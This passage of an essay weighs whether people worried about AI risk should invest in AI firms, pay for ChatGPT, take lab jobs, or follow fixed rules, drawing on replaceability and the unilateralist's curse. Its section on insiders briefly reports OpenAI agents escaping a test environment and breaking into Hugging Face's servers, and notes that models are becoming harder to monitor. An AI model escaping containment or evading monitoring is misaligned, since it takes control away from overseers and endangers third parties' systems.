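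Ngo respected the decision but questioned the point about signalling. People can buy shares in a company they dislike simply to make money, so buying them signals approval only in a community whose members expect each other not to fund things they oppose. The AI safety community may be one, since its members argue about who invested in Anthropic.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of Anthropic's first investors, has roughly a policy of investing in AI and spending the profits on AI safety. He accepts that it is fair to criticise someone who worries about AI for investing in it, and says that the risk of signalling approval gave him pause too. But he has more to give away when AI companies do well, which is when he thinks safety funding is needed most. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had not invested.

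Tallinn's policy works only if he can sell the shares in time. He admits that it doesn't work very well if AI becomes dangerous soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell. Anthropic's arrival on the stock market should make selling easier for its investors. One of his critics also thought that investing in a company makes it socially harder to speak out against it later.

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose someone invested $100,000 in Anthropic when the world was spending only $10 billion a year on AI. Under the assumptions used for the subscription, this would have brought AI about a minute and a half closer, and it would take 16 minutes of safety progress to make up for it. If the shares grew a hundredfold and the investor gave the resulting $10 million to safety research, the field would gain about 26 hours of progress, so investing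 would be much better than not investing.

Dai could object that this calculation treats the investment as an average contribution to AI, when the first investors in a new company may help to create another serious competitor. If Anthropic sped up the race between companies for years, its early investors share responsibility for much more than a minute and a half. Tallinn doubts that the early investors had this much influence, because he thinks Anthropic could easily have raised the money elsewhere.

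The calculation also assumes that the investor could spend $10 million well. Dai says he doesn't regret his decision, partly because he finds it hard to identify people he is confident won't do more harm than good. When MIRI was trying to build a safe AI, he thought it should campaign for a pause. Now that MIRI campaigns for one, he worries that it focuses too much on misalignment and is too confident about it. Others have pointed out that many donors who care about AI risk already hold a lot of Anthropic stock. If Anthropic does well, those donors will have plenty of money, and another $10 million will do less good.

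Dai thinks the investment would be justified only if his giving were clearly beneficial, which is a high standard. But if he is right that well-meaning donors often make things worse, a hundredfold return could just as easily have let him do more harm.

### Paying for ChatGPT

The argument about whether safety researchers should pay for ChatGPT involves much smaller sums. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called them negligible, and on the illustrative figures he was right. Suppose there are 3,000 safety researchers, and 10% more of them would speed up safety research by 3%. Each researcher then advances the field by about 53 minutes a year. A subscription brings dangerous AI 2.3 milliseconds closer, which is as bad as losing 23 milliseconds of safety progress. The subscription would be worth having if it saved the researcher about one minute of work a year.

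Ngo thought people who hesitated were really worried about what their purchase would signal and how it would affect other people's behaviour. He worried about the same effects from not buying. He wanted safety researchers to be curious about AI and enjoy studying it, and he doubted that hacker culture could have developed among people boycotting computers. He also thought groups that try to do good often choose a virtue loosely connected with their goal, then display it until the connection disappears.

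One critic thought it reasonable to refuse to fund the company leading the AI race, even if the money made little difference. The critic compared people who refuse to climate activists who don't fly, drive or eat meat. These activists may hardly mention their sacrifices, but opponents can't call them hypocrites, which makes their arguments more convincing. Ngo agreed that such sacrifices are admirable, though he saw them as another way of signalling virtue.

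The critic's point applies best to people who campaign in public. A campaigner for a pause might gain some trust by doing without ChatGPT, and lose little. A safety researcher who rarely speaks to outsiders gains little credibility by refusing to pay for it, and may learn less about the systems the research is meant to make safer.

Many more people had other reasons to stop paying in 2026. A campaign called QuitGPT began in early February, and TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to political complaints. Some supporters objected to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, while others objected to the US immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applications. Interest grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and by March the campaign claimed that over 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *Cancel ChatGPT*).

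That number doesn't show how many people cancelled, because it included people who had only shared messages about the boycott. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, noticed that the website seemed to count anyone who ticked any of several boxes, only one of which said they had cancelled a subscription. ChatGPT also kept growing, though it might have grown faster without the boycott. DoNews reports that it had over 50 million individual subscribers and nine million paying business users in February, and more than 100 million paying users in December.

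Even if all 1.5 million had cancelled a $240 subscription for a year, the illustrative figures imply a delay of less than an hour. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* explains that the campaign encouraged people to move to other chatbots, so the real delay was probably much shorter. A subscriber who switches from ChatGPT to a competitor takes $20 a month from one AI company and gives it to another. Switching makes sense as a protest against OpenAI's politics, but somebody who wants to slow AI down would have to cancel without switching.

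People who use ChatGPT for free can't be sure whether quitting would help or hurt OpenAI. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that quitting saves the company the cost of answering their questions, but may also make investors less confident in it.

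## Whether someone else would do the work, and what is lost by refusing it

A programmer who turns down a job at OpenAI may not slow AI down, because the company can usually hire someone else. The effect of refusing depends on the programmer's replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work instead. Critics of withdrawal add that when people worried about AI refuse these jobs, they have less influence on how companies build it.

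### What happens after a refusal

People who say "someone else would do it anyway" may be right that the company would fill the job, but they also need to ask who would take it and what the person who refused would do instead.

Companies don't make up for every refusal. When a worker withdraws, they have to offer slightly higher pay to attract another, and at higher pay they hire slightly fewer people. Suppose that when pay rises by 1%, companies want *d*% fewer workers and *s*% more people want the work. On average, each refusal then reduces the number of people employed by

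*d* ÷ (*d* + *s*).

As an illustration with invented values, suppose *d* is 1. Many people can program web pages, so *s* might be 4 for that job, and the industry loses a fifth of a worker each time someone refuses it. For leading the training of a large model, which few people can do, *s* might be only 0.25, and the industry loses four-fifths of a worker with each refusal.

The replacement may also work faster or slower. Suppose a capabilities researcher who would bring AI five minutes closer each year turns down a job, and there is an 80% chance that someone equally productive takes it. The refusal delays AI by one minute a year on average. If the replacement is keener and would bring AI six and a half minutes closer, the delay is

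5 − 0.8 × 6.5 = −0.2 minutes,

which means that refusing brings AI about 12 seconds closer.

What the researcher does next can matter more than either of these. On the figures used for ChatGPT subscriptions, an extra safety researcher advances the field by about 53 minutes a year, and delaying AI by a minute is worth about ten minutes of safety progress. Moving into safety research would therefore do about five times as much good as the one-minute delay. But if there is also an 80% chance that somebody equally good would have taken the safety job, the researcher adds only about 11 minutes a year. People who consider themselves replaceable at an AI company should apply the same discount to the job they would take instead.

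### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of a replaceable worker in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. Worry about the rival is part of why the older man wants George to take the job.

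If only outcomes matter, George should accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he objected to the idea that it was obviously right. On this view, George is as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself, and his opposition to these weapons is just one more preference to add to everybody else's. Williams thought that commitments like this are part of what a person's life is about. Someone who has to drop them whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome can no longer act from their own convictions, which is what Williams meant by an attack on integrity.

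Wei Dai's wish not to get personally involved in Anthropic seems to come from a similar concern. A researcher who thinks OpenAI's next model could kill everyone can refuse to train it, even if a colleague will certainly do the work instead. But Williams didn't think integrity always comes first. In a companion case, a captain is about to kill twenty prisoners but will spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. Williams allowed that shooting might be right.

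Integrity can also favour taking the job, since somebody whose deepest commitment is to making AI safe might act on it by joining OpenAI. Williams's argument therefore explains why people may refuse work that someone else will do, but it gives them little reason to ask others to refuse. Unlike George, applicants to AI companies almost never know exactly who would replace them or how keen that person would be.

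### The costs of withdrawal

In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, 307th argues that one loss when worried people stay out of AI is caution inside the leading companies. In 2023, 307th thought it likely that people who took the risk very seriously would build the first AGI with "utmost caution", and that if they all resigned, others would build it. Byrnes replied that companies could be much more or much less careful than they were, and that experts disagree about whether even the greatest caution would be enough.

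In another discussion, 307th imagined that the most worried fifth of capabilities researchers moved to alignment, and guessed that this would slow AI by 5–10%. Christiano's guess about extra researchers implies a similar figure, around 6%. 307th thought the slowdown was not worth it, because the researchers who remained would be people who had ignored the danger. But if AGI were ten years away, such a slowdown would delay it by roughly six months to a year, which Soares would probably consider well worthwhile.

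Withdrawal could also mean fewer alignment jobs. Companies that worry about AI pay for alignment research, and in 2023 more qualified people wanted to do it than could find work. Byrnes agreed that this would be a loss, especially while donors were giving the field too little money. Another reader pointed out that people who refuse AI work can still be useful by going into government or campaigning, founding a charity, or earning money elsewhere and giving it away. Anyone who joins an AI company isn't available to do these things.

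Researchers outside the companies have less computing power, less practical knowledge and less access to the newest models. 307th also expects the people who build AI to ignore outsiders' work. Byrnes doubts that safety researchers need the newest models, and one reader argued that the best alignment work is theoretical. That reader thought caution was the safer mistake, because unnecessary caution would slow some alignment work but slow capabilities even more. This seems wrong if only worried people hold back, since nearly all alignment researchers are worried and most capabilities researchers are not.

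Another commenter, an engineer, argued that theory can't solve the problem of adoption. Even if a small group found a way to align AI, every leading company would still have to use it, and a group that carefully avoids talking to the companies can't make that happen.

The prospect that someone else would do the work is sometimes a reason for secrecy, though. Byrnes often has ideas that would be important if true and that other people would have to discover on the way to AGI, and he keeps them to himself. If an idea is right, someone else will eventually publish it, and he can then discuss it freely. The world loses little by waiting, and if nobody else is close to the idea, his silence may delay AGI.

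The hardest loss to judge is credibility. 307th expects governments to ignore warnings about AI if no leading AI researchers share them. One reader thought this was backwards, and that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio were more credible because they were independent. 307th replied that both had earned respect by publishing AI research, which students worried about AI now hear they should avoid. The reader knew of nobody who objected to the kind of research that had persuaded Russell and Bengio, and thought new professors would take decades to reach their standing. 307th's point matters less if AGI comes sooner than that.

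Another reader pointed out that many refusals together can also be enough to shift expert opinion. Byrnes mentioned a related problem, that insiders can look like hypocrites if they campaign against AGI while working to build it.

The resignation of Jacob Coxon in September 2026 offers some evidence for both sides. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He left before he owned any of his Anthropic shares, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

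Huamani reports that Coxon's posts reached over 100 million people overnight. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, though their leaders showed little urgency. One senior Democrat thought that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The speaker of New York's city council later asked Coxon to testify at a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

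Coxon could resign only because he had joined the company, and giving up his shares surely helped people believe him. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, also helped by publicly agreeing that AI could cause human extinction. But a few such people may be enough, and thousands more don't need to work on capabilities to make such warnings credible.

### Safety jobs at AI companies

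Many people who worry about AI hope that a safety job will let them keep the advantages of working inside an AI company. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that even this does harm. Methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products. Research on a dangerous ability can inspire somebody to build it. A company under competitive pressure can reassign its safety researchers to other work, and they have to comply or lose their jobs. A serious-looking safety team also helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

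Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and advertised jobs at these companies. Some of the jobs, such as IT support and product engineering, had little to do with safety. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that for some people a job at a leading laboratory, even one outside safety, can be the best next step. In its own article on the subject, the organisation advised "an enormous amount of care" before joining a company that might do great harm. Ellen answered that people can click through to a vacancy without reading the article. The complaint is fair, and a warning beside each vacancy would largely address it.

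One commenter argued that if a safety-minded person declines a job at an AI company, someone less skilled and less concerned will take it, and the company will use that person's work to reassure the public instead. The commenter also thought that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so each person who argues persuasively that AI could kill everyone makes the whole company more careful. This might even justify taking a capabilities job, because managers find it harder to dismiss an engineer who worries about safety than someone whose job is safety.

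Ellen would prefer that a less talented person take the job, because a weak safety team makes a company look worse. Ellen also considered a whole community ceasing to recommend these jobs, which could change public opinion in a way that one refusal can't. Replaceability matters less when people coordinate like this, because the likely replacements are refusing too.

The commenter's argument seems to overstate the difference one safety researcher makes. The runner-up for a safety job has usually chosen to apply for safety jobs, so they probably worry about AI too. A worried person who takes a capabilities job is more likely to displace somebody unconcerned, and should therefore expect to have more influence on the company's beliefs, but their work does more direct harm by bringing AI closer.

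In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander compared the AI field to a world in which oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". They would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored with protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety did work like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI had helped start the leading companies.

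Alexander mostly defended the alliance, though readers often take his comparison as an argument for leaving it. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt the ones that can be shamed, and others would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044, and admitted that he had made up the dates. Safety researchers might also lose their jobs at these companies and the goodwill of other AI researchers.

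One of 307th's readers made the opposite point by comparing AI companies to oil companies. An employee might join Shell to argue for renewable energy, but oil companies also gain public acceptance by paying for such work, and then use that acceptance to open new oil fields. AI companies could use their safety departments in the same way.

How well the comparison with fossil fuels works depends on whether it matters who builds AGI. A barrel of oil warms the planet equally whoever pumps it. AI is different if a careful company is much less likely than a careless one to cause a catastrophe, and good people then have a reason to join the careful company. Fortune (2026) describes this as the theory that a company should build AGI first because no rival will act as responsibly. But if Soares is right that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it makes little difference who succeeds, and the comparison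 seems to apply even to the most responsible company.

Joe Carlsmith considered most of these objections before he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he feels worse when he imagines the world without Anthropic, although he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm. He doesn't think the company's overall effect settles whether to work there, because he knows people at companies he considers much worse whose own work still seems to him useful and right.

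He accepts that too many safety researchers may be gathering at Anthropic and that by joining he adds to the problem. He also worries about his independence. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he may write freely about everything else as long as he speaks only for himself. If this arrangement failed, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably quit even if his shares lost their value. These precautions make it easier to act on doubts, but they don't remove the bias that a salary creates, which is one reason some people prefer fixed rules.

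### Whether insiders change what companies do

Safety-minded people have changed what AI companies do, but they haven't always made them more cautious. A critical 2025 history of Anthropic's founders, which draws on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, focuses on their earlier years at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. At the time, a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but other leaders supported him and he got his way.

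He argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and then hold back its release, which would give the company time to make it safe. His team also expected that someone else would soon build one if they didn't. Hao found little evidence for that. After GPT-3, researchers at Google and Meta asked for money to build similar models, but their leaders didn't fully commit until ChatGPT frightened them. Hao guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

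The author admits that the history is one-sided. Several of the people who wanted to scale up, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were outside Amodei's circle, so the company might have built GPT-3 without him, perhaps more slowly. There is a separate dispute about whether others would soon have trained chatbots on human feedback. Still, the history is strong evidence against assuming that leaders are replaceable. It also weakens the case for gaining influence inside a company, because people who worried about AI and had that influence used it to go faster.

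Insiders have since used their positions to ask for limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' appeal to the US government that Clark described. The signatories wrote that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If a chief scientist feels this pressure, a junior safety researcher probably can't persuade a company to stop. But insiders can help governments set limits for all the companies at once, as 307th hoped they would.

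An insider can easily lose that position, as three of OpenAI's safety researchers did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes.

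OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in.

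The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Communicating with METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its rules for such an investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and notice if it plans something harmful. He says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety before its short-term interests.

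Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email, not outside researchers. She had been given the access for recruiting, and says that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that the department didn't. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press, and say the resulting article damaged their own work.

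Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Even if the company is right about every violation, other employees may now be unsure what they can safely tell an outside evaluator. Korbak and colleagues say this is already making people they used to work with afraid to speak. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies abandoning its commitment to safety.

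The three probably achieved something before they left. METR got enough access to publish a detailed report on the break-in, and in September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. But the researchers also write that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, although Pachocki has said publicly that he wants to prevent this. Insiders understood the problem, including one near the top, but that was apparently not enough to solve it.

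To show that insiders make a difference, someone would need to find a decision that slowed a company down or cost it money, and that it would not have made without them. A record of a delayed release and the objection that caused the delay would be good evidence. The size of a safety team would not be good evidence, because a company that cared only about its reputation would also hire a large one. Comparing companies helps a little, but those with many worried employees may have had more cautious leaders from the start.

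Departures are a better test, because the leaders usually stay the same. If OpenAI now gives METR less access, or starts building models whose reasoning nobody can read, that will suggest the three researchers had been preventing these changes. It won't prove it, since the company might have already wanted to make the changes and dismissed the researchers for obstructing them. If OpenAI keeps its promises, either it would have done so without the researchers or the publicity helped ensure that it did.

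People who take these jobs can test their own influence more directly. Byrnes suggests that people who join OpenAI to promote safety keep asking what they are really working on, whether they are making the arguments they planned to make, and whether colleagues are changing their minds in ways they would not endorse. These questions are most useful if people write down before they start which decisions they hope to change and what would make them leave. An employee who can't point to any such change after a few years has probably mostly helped the company do what it would have done anyway.

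## Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

People who ask whether their jobs at an AI company do more good than harm usually hope the answer is yes, because their salaries, and often their shares and friendships, depend on the job. Someone who expects to judge badly in that position might do better to adopt a rule in advance, such as never working on capabilities, and keep to it even when an exception looks justified.

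People can favour a rule against all work that might speed up AI even if they care only about outcomes. Rule consequentialists, for example, think an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. If people make worse decisions by weighing every case than by following a simple rule, they have reason to follow the rule.

### The case for a fixed rule

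Conjecture argued in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that people judge capabilities work too kindly, finding reasons for it more readily than reasons against it, because it brings more money and prestige than alignment research. This argument is stronger for employees of AI companies now than it was in 2023, because Anthropic has since gone public and an employee who owns shares has a lot to lose by deciding that the company does harm.

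Conjecture also worried that any group can advance capabilities without asking anyone else. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this freedom to act alone causes trouble even if everyone means well and nobody is biased. Suppose several research groups have the same dangerous idea, and each will publish it if it thinks publication would do more good than harm. One publication is enough to spread the idea, so whether it spreads depends on the judgement of the most optimistic group.

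In their model, each group's estimate of an idea's value equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, publication does harm, but a group will think it does good whenever its error is greater than 1. The probability of this, *p*, is about 16%. If *N* groups judge independently, the probability that at least one publishes is

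1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

which is 16% for one group, about 50% for four and 82% for ten.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He decided at first to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues don't say he was wrong to speak, but AI researchers who make an exception because a careless rival seems close behind could overestimate the rival in the same way.

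A group that knows about the curse can correct for it by publishing only when an idea's estimated value is above a threshold higher than zero. In a version of the model where ideas range from harmful to helpful, with an average value of zero, two groups do best if each uses a threshold of 0.54. With four groups, the best threshold is about 1. A rule against publishing anything corrects for the same problem more crudely.

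The unilateralist's curse is a better argument for keeping secrets than for refusing jobs at AI companies. One leak can make an idea public, but companies will train new models even if worried people refuse to help, so a single engineer rarely determines whether a model gets trained.

Conjecture's other argument for strictness is that small exceptions add up. By Christiano's guesses, an average safety researcher brings AI half a minute closer each year, which seems negligible, but 3,000 of them bring it 25 hours closer. But the benefits of their work add up too, so if each researcher does more good than harm, all 3,000 together do as well. The total matters more when each additional person who makes the same exception adds less benefit. For example, ten worried engineers might be enough to make a company's leaders listen, while the next hundred would speed up AI without adding much influence.

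A fixed rule is also easier for other people to check, because they can find out whether a campaigner for a pause works on capabilities but can't see whether the campaigner weighed the harms and benefits honestly before taking the job. Publicly refusing such work therefore shows sincerity better than a private calculation does. In the discussion of *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, Byrnes compared this attitude to the doctor's principle of doing no harm, without saying whether he shared it.

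### What an overwhelming case would be

Conjecture concluded that a convincing argument for advancing capabilities isn't enough, and wrote, "The case should be overwhelming." Its main concern was people who advance capabilities on purpose because they expect this to help alignment. It also worried, though less, about the side effects of safety research.

An overwhelming case could be one where the expected benefit is much larger than the expected harm. Suppose pay and prestige make people overestimate the ratio of good to harm in their work by a factor of three. A project that seems to do twice as much good as harm would then really do only two-thirds as much good as harm. People with this bias should refuse any project that doesn't seem to do at least three times as much good as harm.

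It could also mean that people must be almost certain of doing more good than harm. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 5 units of harm. The expected benefit is 6 and the expected harm is 2, so it passes the three-to-one test, but nobody could be almost certain that it would do more good than harm. Conjecture seems to want near-certainty, since it asks for arguments that the work will "obviously" help alignment enough to be worth the downsides.

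The argument about bias supports the three-to-one test better than it supports the demand for certainty. People who overestimate the benefits of their work can correct for that without refusing every risky project. If they required near-certainty for all their work, they would also have to give up most safety research, because hardly anyone can be sure that a particular project will help.

Rohin Shah disliked the idea of a higher burden of proof. He wanted Conjecture to argue directly that the harm from faster progress outweighed the benefit of removing overhangs. A direct argument would be better where people can settle the question, but Conjecture was worried about people who have reasons to settle it in their own favour.

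### Whether safety researchers have these biases

Shah doubted that most alignment researchers felt this pressure. He hadn't felt it in either place he had worked, DeepMind and CHAI, a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley. He thought other influences would be more familiar to them, including discomfort at perhaps helping to end humanity, pressure from the safety community to avoid capabilities work, and a preference for mathematical or philosophical puzzles over engineering. Many also wanted to do something important, which could lead them into either kind of research. He said community pressure and the wish to do something important affected him most.

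He also thought people had put more effort into persuading safety researchers to be cautious than into persuading them to advance capabilities. He could think of few arguments for advancing capabilities beyond a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and Sotala's post.

The commenter who had joined OpenAI did feel drawn to money and prestige, and also had to resist wishful thinking about the danger. Conjecture replied to Shah that alignment researchers are part of the wider world, care about status and often work at companies that build advanced AI. Shah agreed that researchers whose colleagues admire capabilities work should worry about bias, but he objected that Conjecture had prescribed a remedy without finding out how other people's incentives differed from its own.

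A rule meant to correct a bias makes judgement worse if it pushes in the wrong direction. If a safety researcher's friends already disapprove of anything close to capabilities work, a strict rule adds to the researcher's bias towards refusing it. An engineer who owns valuable shares in an AI company probably needs the rule more, but also has more reason to reject it.

Christiano made a different objection to Hendrycks, whose emphasis on capabilities externalities he saw as deontology, an ethics of strict rules, in a case where most of the good arguments for deontology don't apply. A strict rule against lying, for example, protects people who rely on what others tell them, and guards against the mistakes people often make about the results of lying for a good cause. But a safety researcher who publishes a paper that might bring AI half a minute closer isn't deceiving or betraying anybody.

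But Christiano was talking about the side effects of safety research, and he was less comfortable with deliberate acceleration. In his comments on Conjecture's post, he wrote that Anthropic's work also sped up AI but seemed good in expectation. He still wouldn't do that work himself, partly because of "a broader set of moral intuitions". Conjecture asked why he would refuse to join a plan he expected to do good. One possible answer is that he didn't fully trust his estimate, in which case a rule would be useful.

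### How far the unilateralist's curse goes

The curse depends on people acting on their own impressions without considering why others have held back. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines what happens when they do consider it. Imagine 15 researchers who could each publish a paper that is equally likely to help or harm, and by the same amount. Each researcher's impression is right 75% of the time.

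A researcher with a favourable impression of the paper might reason that publishing makes a difference only if the other 14 stay silent. In that case, the others probably think the paper is harmful, and they are probably right. But if everybody stays silent for this reason, their silence is not evidence about the paper. The solution is for each researcher with a favourable impression to publish with a probability of about 15%, so that nobody can do better by behaving differently.

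With private caution, the probability that somebody publishes a harmful paper is about 43%, compared with 99% if the researchers all follow their impressions. Cautious researchers would also leave a helpful paper unpublished about 18% of the time. If they could consult each other and decide by majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision would be only about 2% for either kind of paper.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any member of a group can block something useful. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if a paper has a true value of +1 and any of four people can veto it, at least one of them will about half the time. A safety team that withholds a paper whenever one colleague objects will lose a lot of good research.

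*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already feel strong pressure to conform, and that many who defied it did great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged other doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have been good for humanity overall. They suggest that people may remember its successes better than its failures, and that the pressure to conform in science is weaker than it used to be.

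Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic raises a similar problem, because in a vote, colleagues who owned shares might have told him to keep quiet.

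One reader of the objection recommended, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Consulting others before acting is good advice for someone about to publish a dangerous idea, since a published idea can't be taken back, but it is worse for someone who wants to criticise their employer, unless the people they consult work elsewhere.

### Byrnes's method

Byrnes wants people to consider each case and keep reconsidering it. One question he suggests for people in safety jobs at OpenAI is whether they are putting pressure on their colleagues in turn. An investor in AI companies would ask what would have happened without the investment, whether it brought any influence, and how they are using that influence.

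A rule against working at OpenAI applies whatever the employee does there. Under Byrnes's case-by-case method, a job could be right in the first year and wrong in the third if the employee has since moved to another project or stopped raising objections.

He treats ideas in a similar way. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he describes a conversation he sometimes has with other alignment researchers. They ask how he thinks future AGI will work, and he declines to answer because his opinions are either wrong or likely to speed up AGI if he shares them. They protest that they need the answer for safety research.

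Byrnes replies that safety researchers can wait until somebody else publishes the idea, and meanwhile work on other problems or make plans for each possible answer. If DeepMind discovers the idea and keeps it secret, its own safety team can do the research, and the secrecy will give that team more time.

A reader suspected that many researchers reject this approach because nobody can solve an engineering problem without discussing it freely. The approach could also lead to something Byrnes worries about, which is leaving safety work until the end. If a slow piece of safety research depends on his secret, waiting for someone else to publish it could use up the years that the research needs. His practice makes most sense when the idea helps capabilities a lot and the safety work that depends on it would be quick.

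Byrnes admits that he finds these decisions stressful and can't tell whether he makes the right ones: "I never know (and never will know)". He still considers deciding case by case far better than following a blanket policy.

A researcher can't learn much from experience either, because he never sees what would have happened if he had decided differently. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan add that a few publishing decisions probably account for most of the effect. Publishing five minor results without doing harm therefore doesn't show that a major one will be safe. Because experience is such a limited guide, even someone who rejects fixed rules has good reason to ask other people for advice.

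### Choosing and publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have more detailed advice to follow. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of the research group Convergence Analysis offer three pieces of advice, from the simplest to the most subtle:

1. Work on a safety topic that has no use for capabilities.
2. Work on a safer part of interpretability.
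3. If confident that the research will do more good than harm, do it cautiously. This means keeping up with how such work can help capabilities, publicly encouraging caution, and thinking about who should see the results.

They consider it safer to learn what an AI values than how it plans, because understanding its planning could help to improve it. They also prefer explanations meant for people to explanations meant for AI, which could use them to improve itself. That distinction matters more in 2026, when AI agents do much of the work at leading companies. Very specialised studies, such as Neel Nanda's analysis of how one small network did modular arithmetic, also seem fairly safe.

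How much caution interpretability research needs is still uncertain. Hendrycks doubted that it had improved leading models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford University site, credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements", but it counts informal analyses that many people wouldn't call interpretability. H3, a language-model design that drew on interpretability findings, helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post, though a commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* thought the case shouldn't change anyone's views much.

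A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post doubted that researchers can separate safe insights from dangerous ones. If people understood a network well enough to write the same program by hand, they would know much more about both aligning it and improving it. The commenter thought it might take years to find out whether an insight had helped more with alignment or with capabilities. If so, the safer topics may be safer mainly because they are less useful, and researchers who follow the first two pieces of advice could avoid the work that matters most, which the third would still allow.

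Hobbhahn and Chan likewise found no general answer. They recommend first showing a few trusted people any results that could greatly help capabilities, and publishing the rest widely. One of the researchers they consulted was sceptical of new strict rules for such complex decisions and thought it was good to publish almost everything. Nanda thought choosing a project mattered more than deciding whether to publish, since work too harmful to publish is usually not worth doing.

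Nanda also thought newcomers worried far too much. A beginner without a mentor probably won't produce good research, let alone accidentally make AI more capable. This supports a suggestion by one of 307th's readers that people should become more careful as their careers advance. Senior researchers are more likely to produce results that matter, but they may also own more shares and have more prestige to protect, which would make it harder for them to judge fairly.

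### Four middle courses

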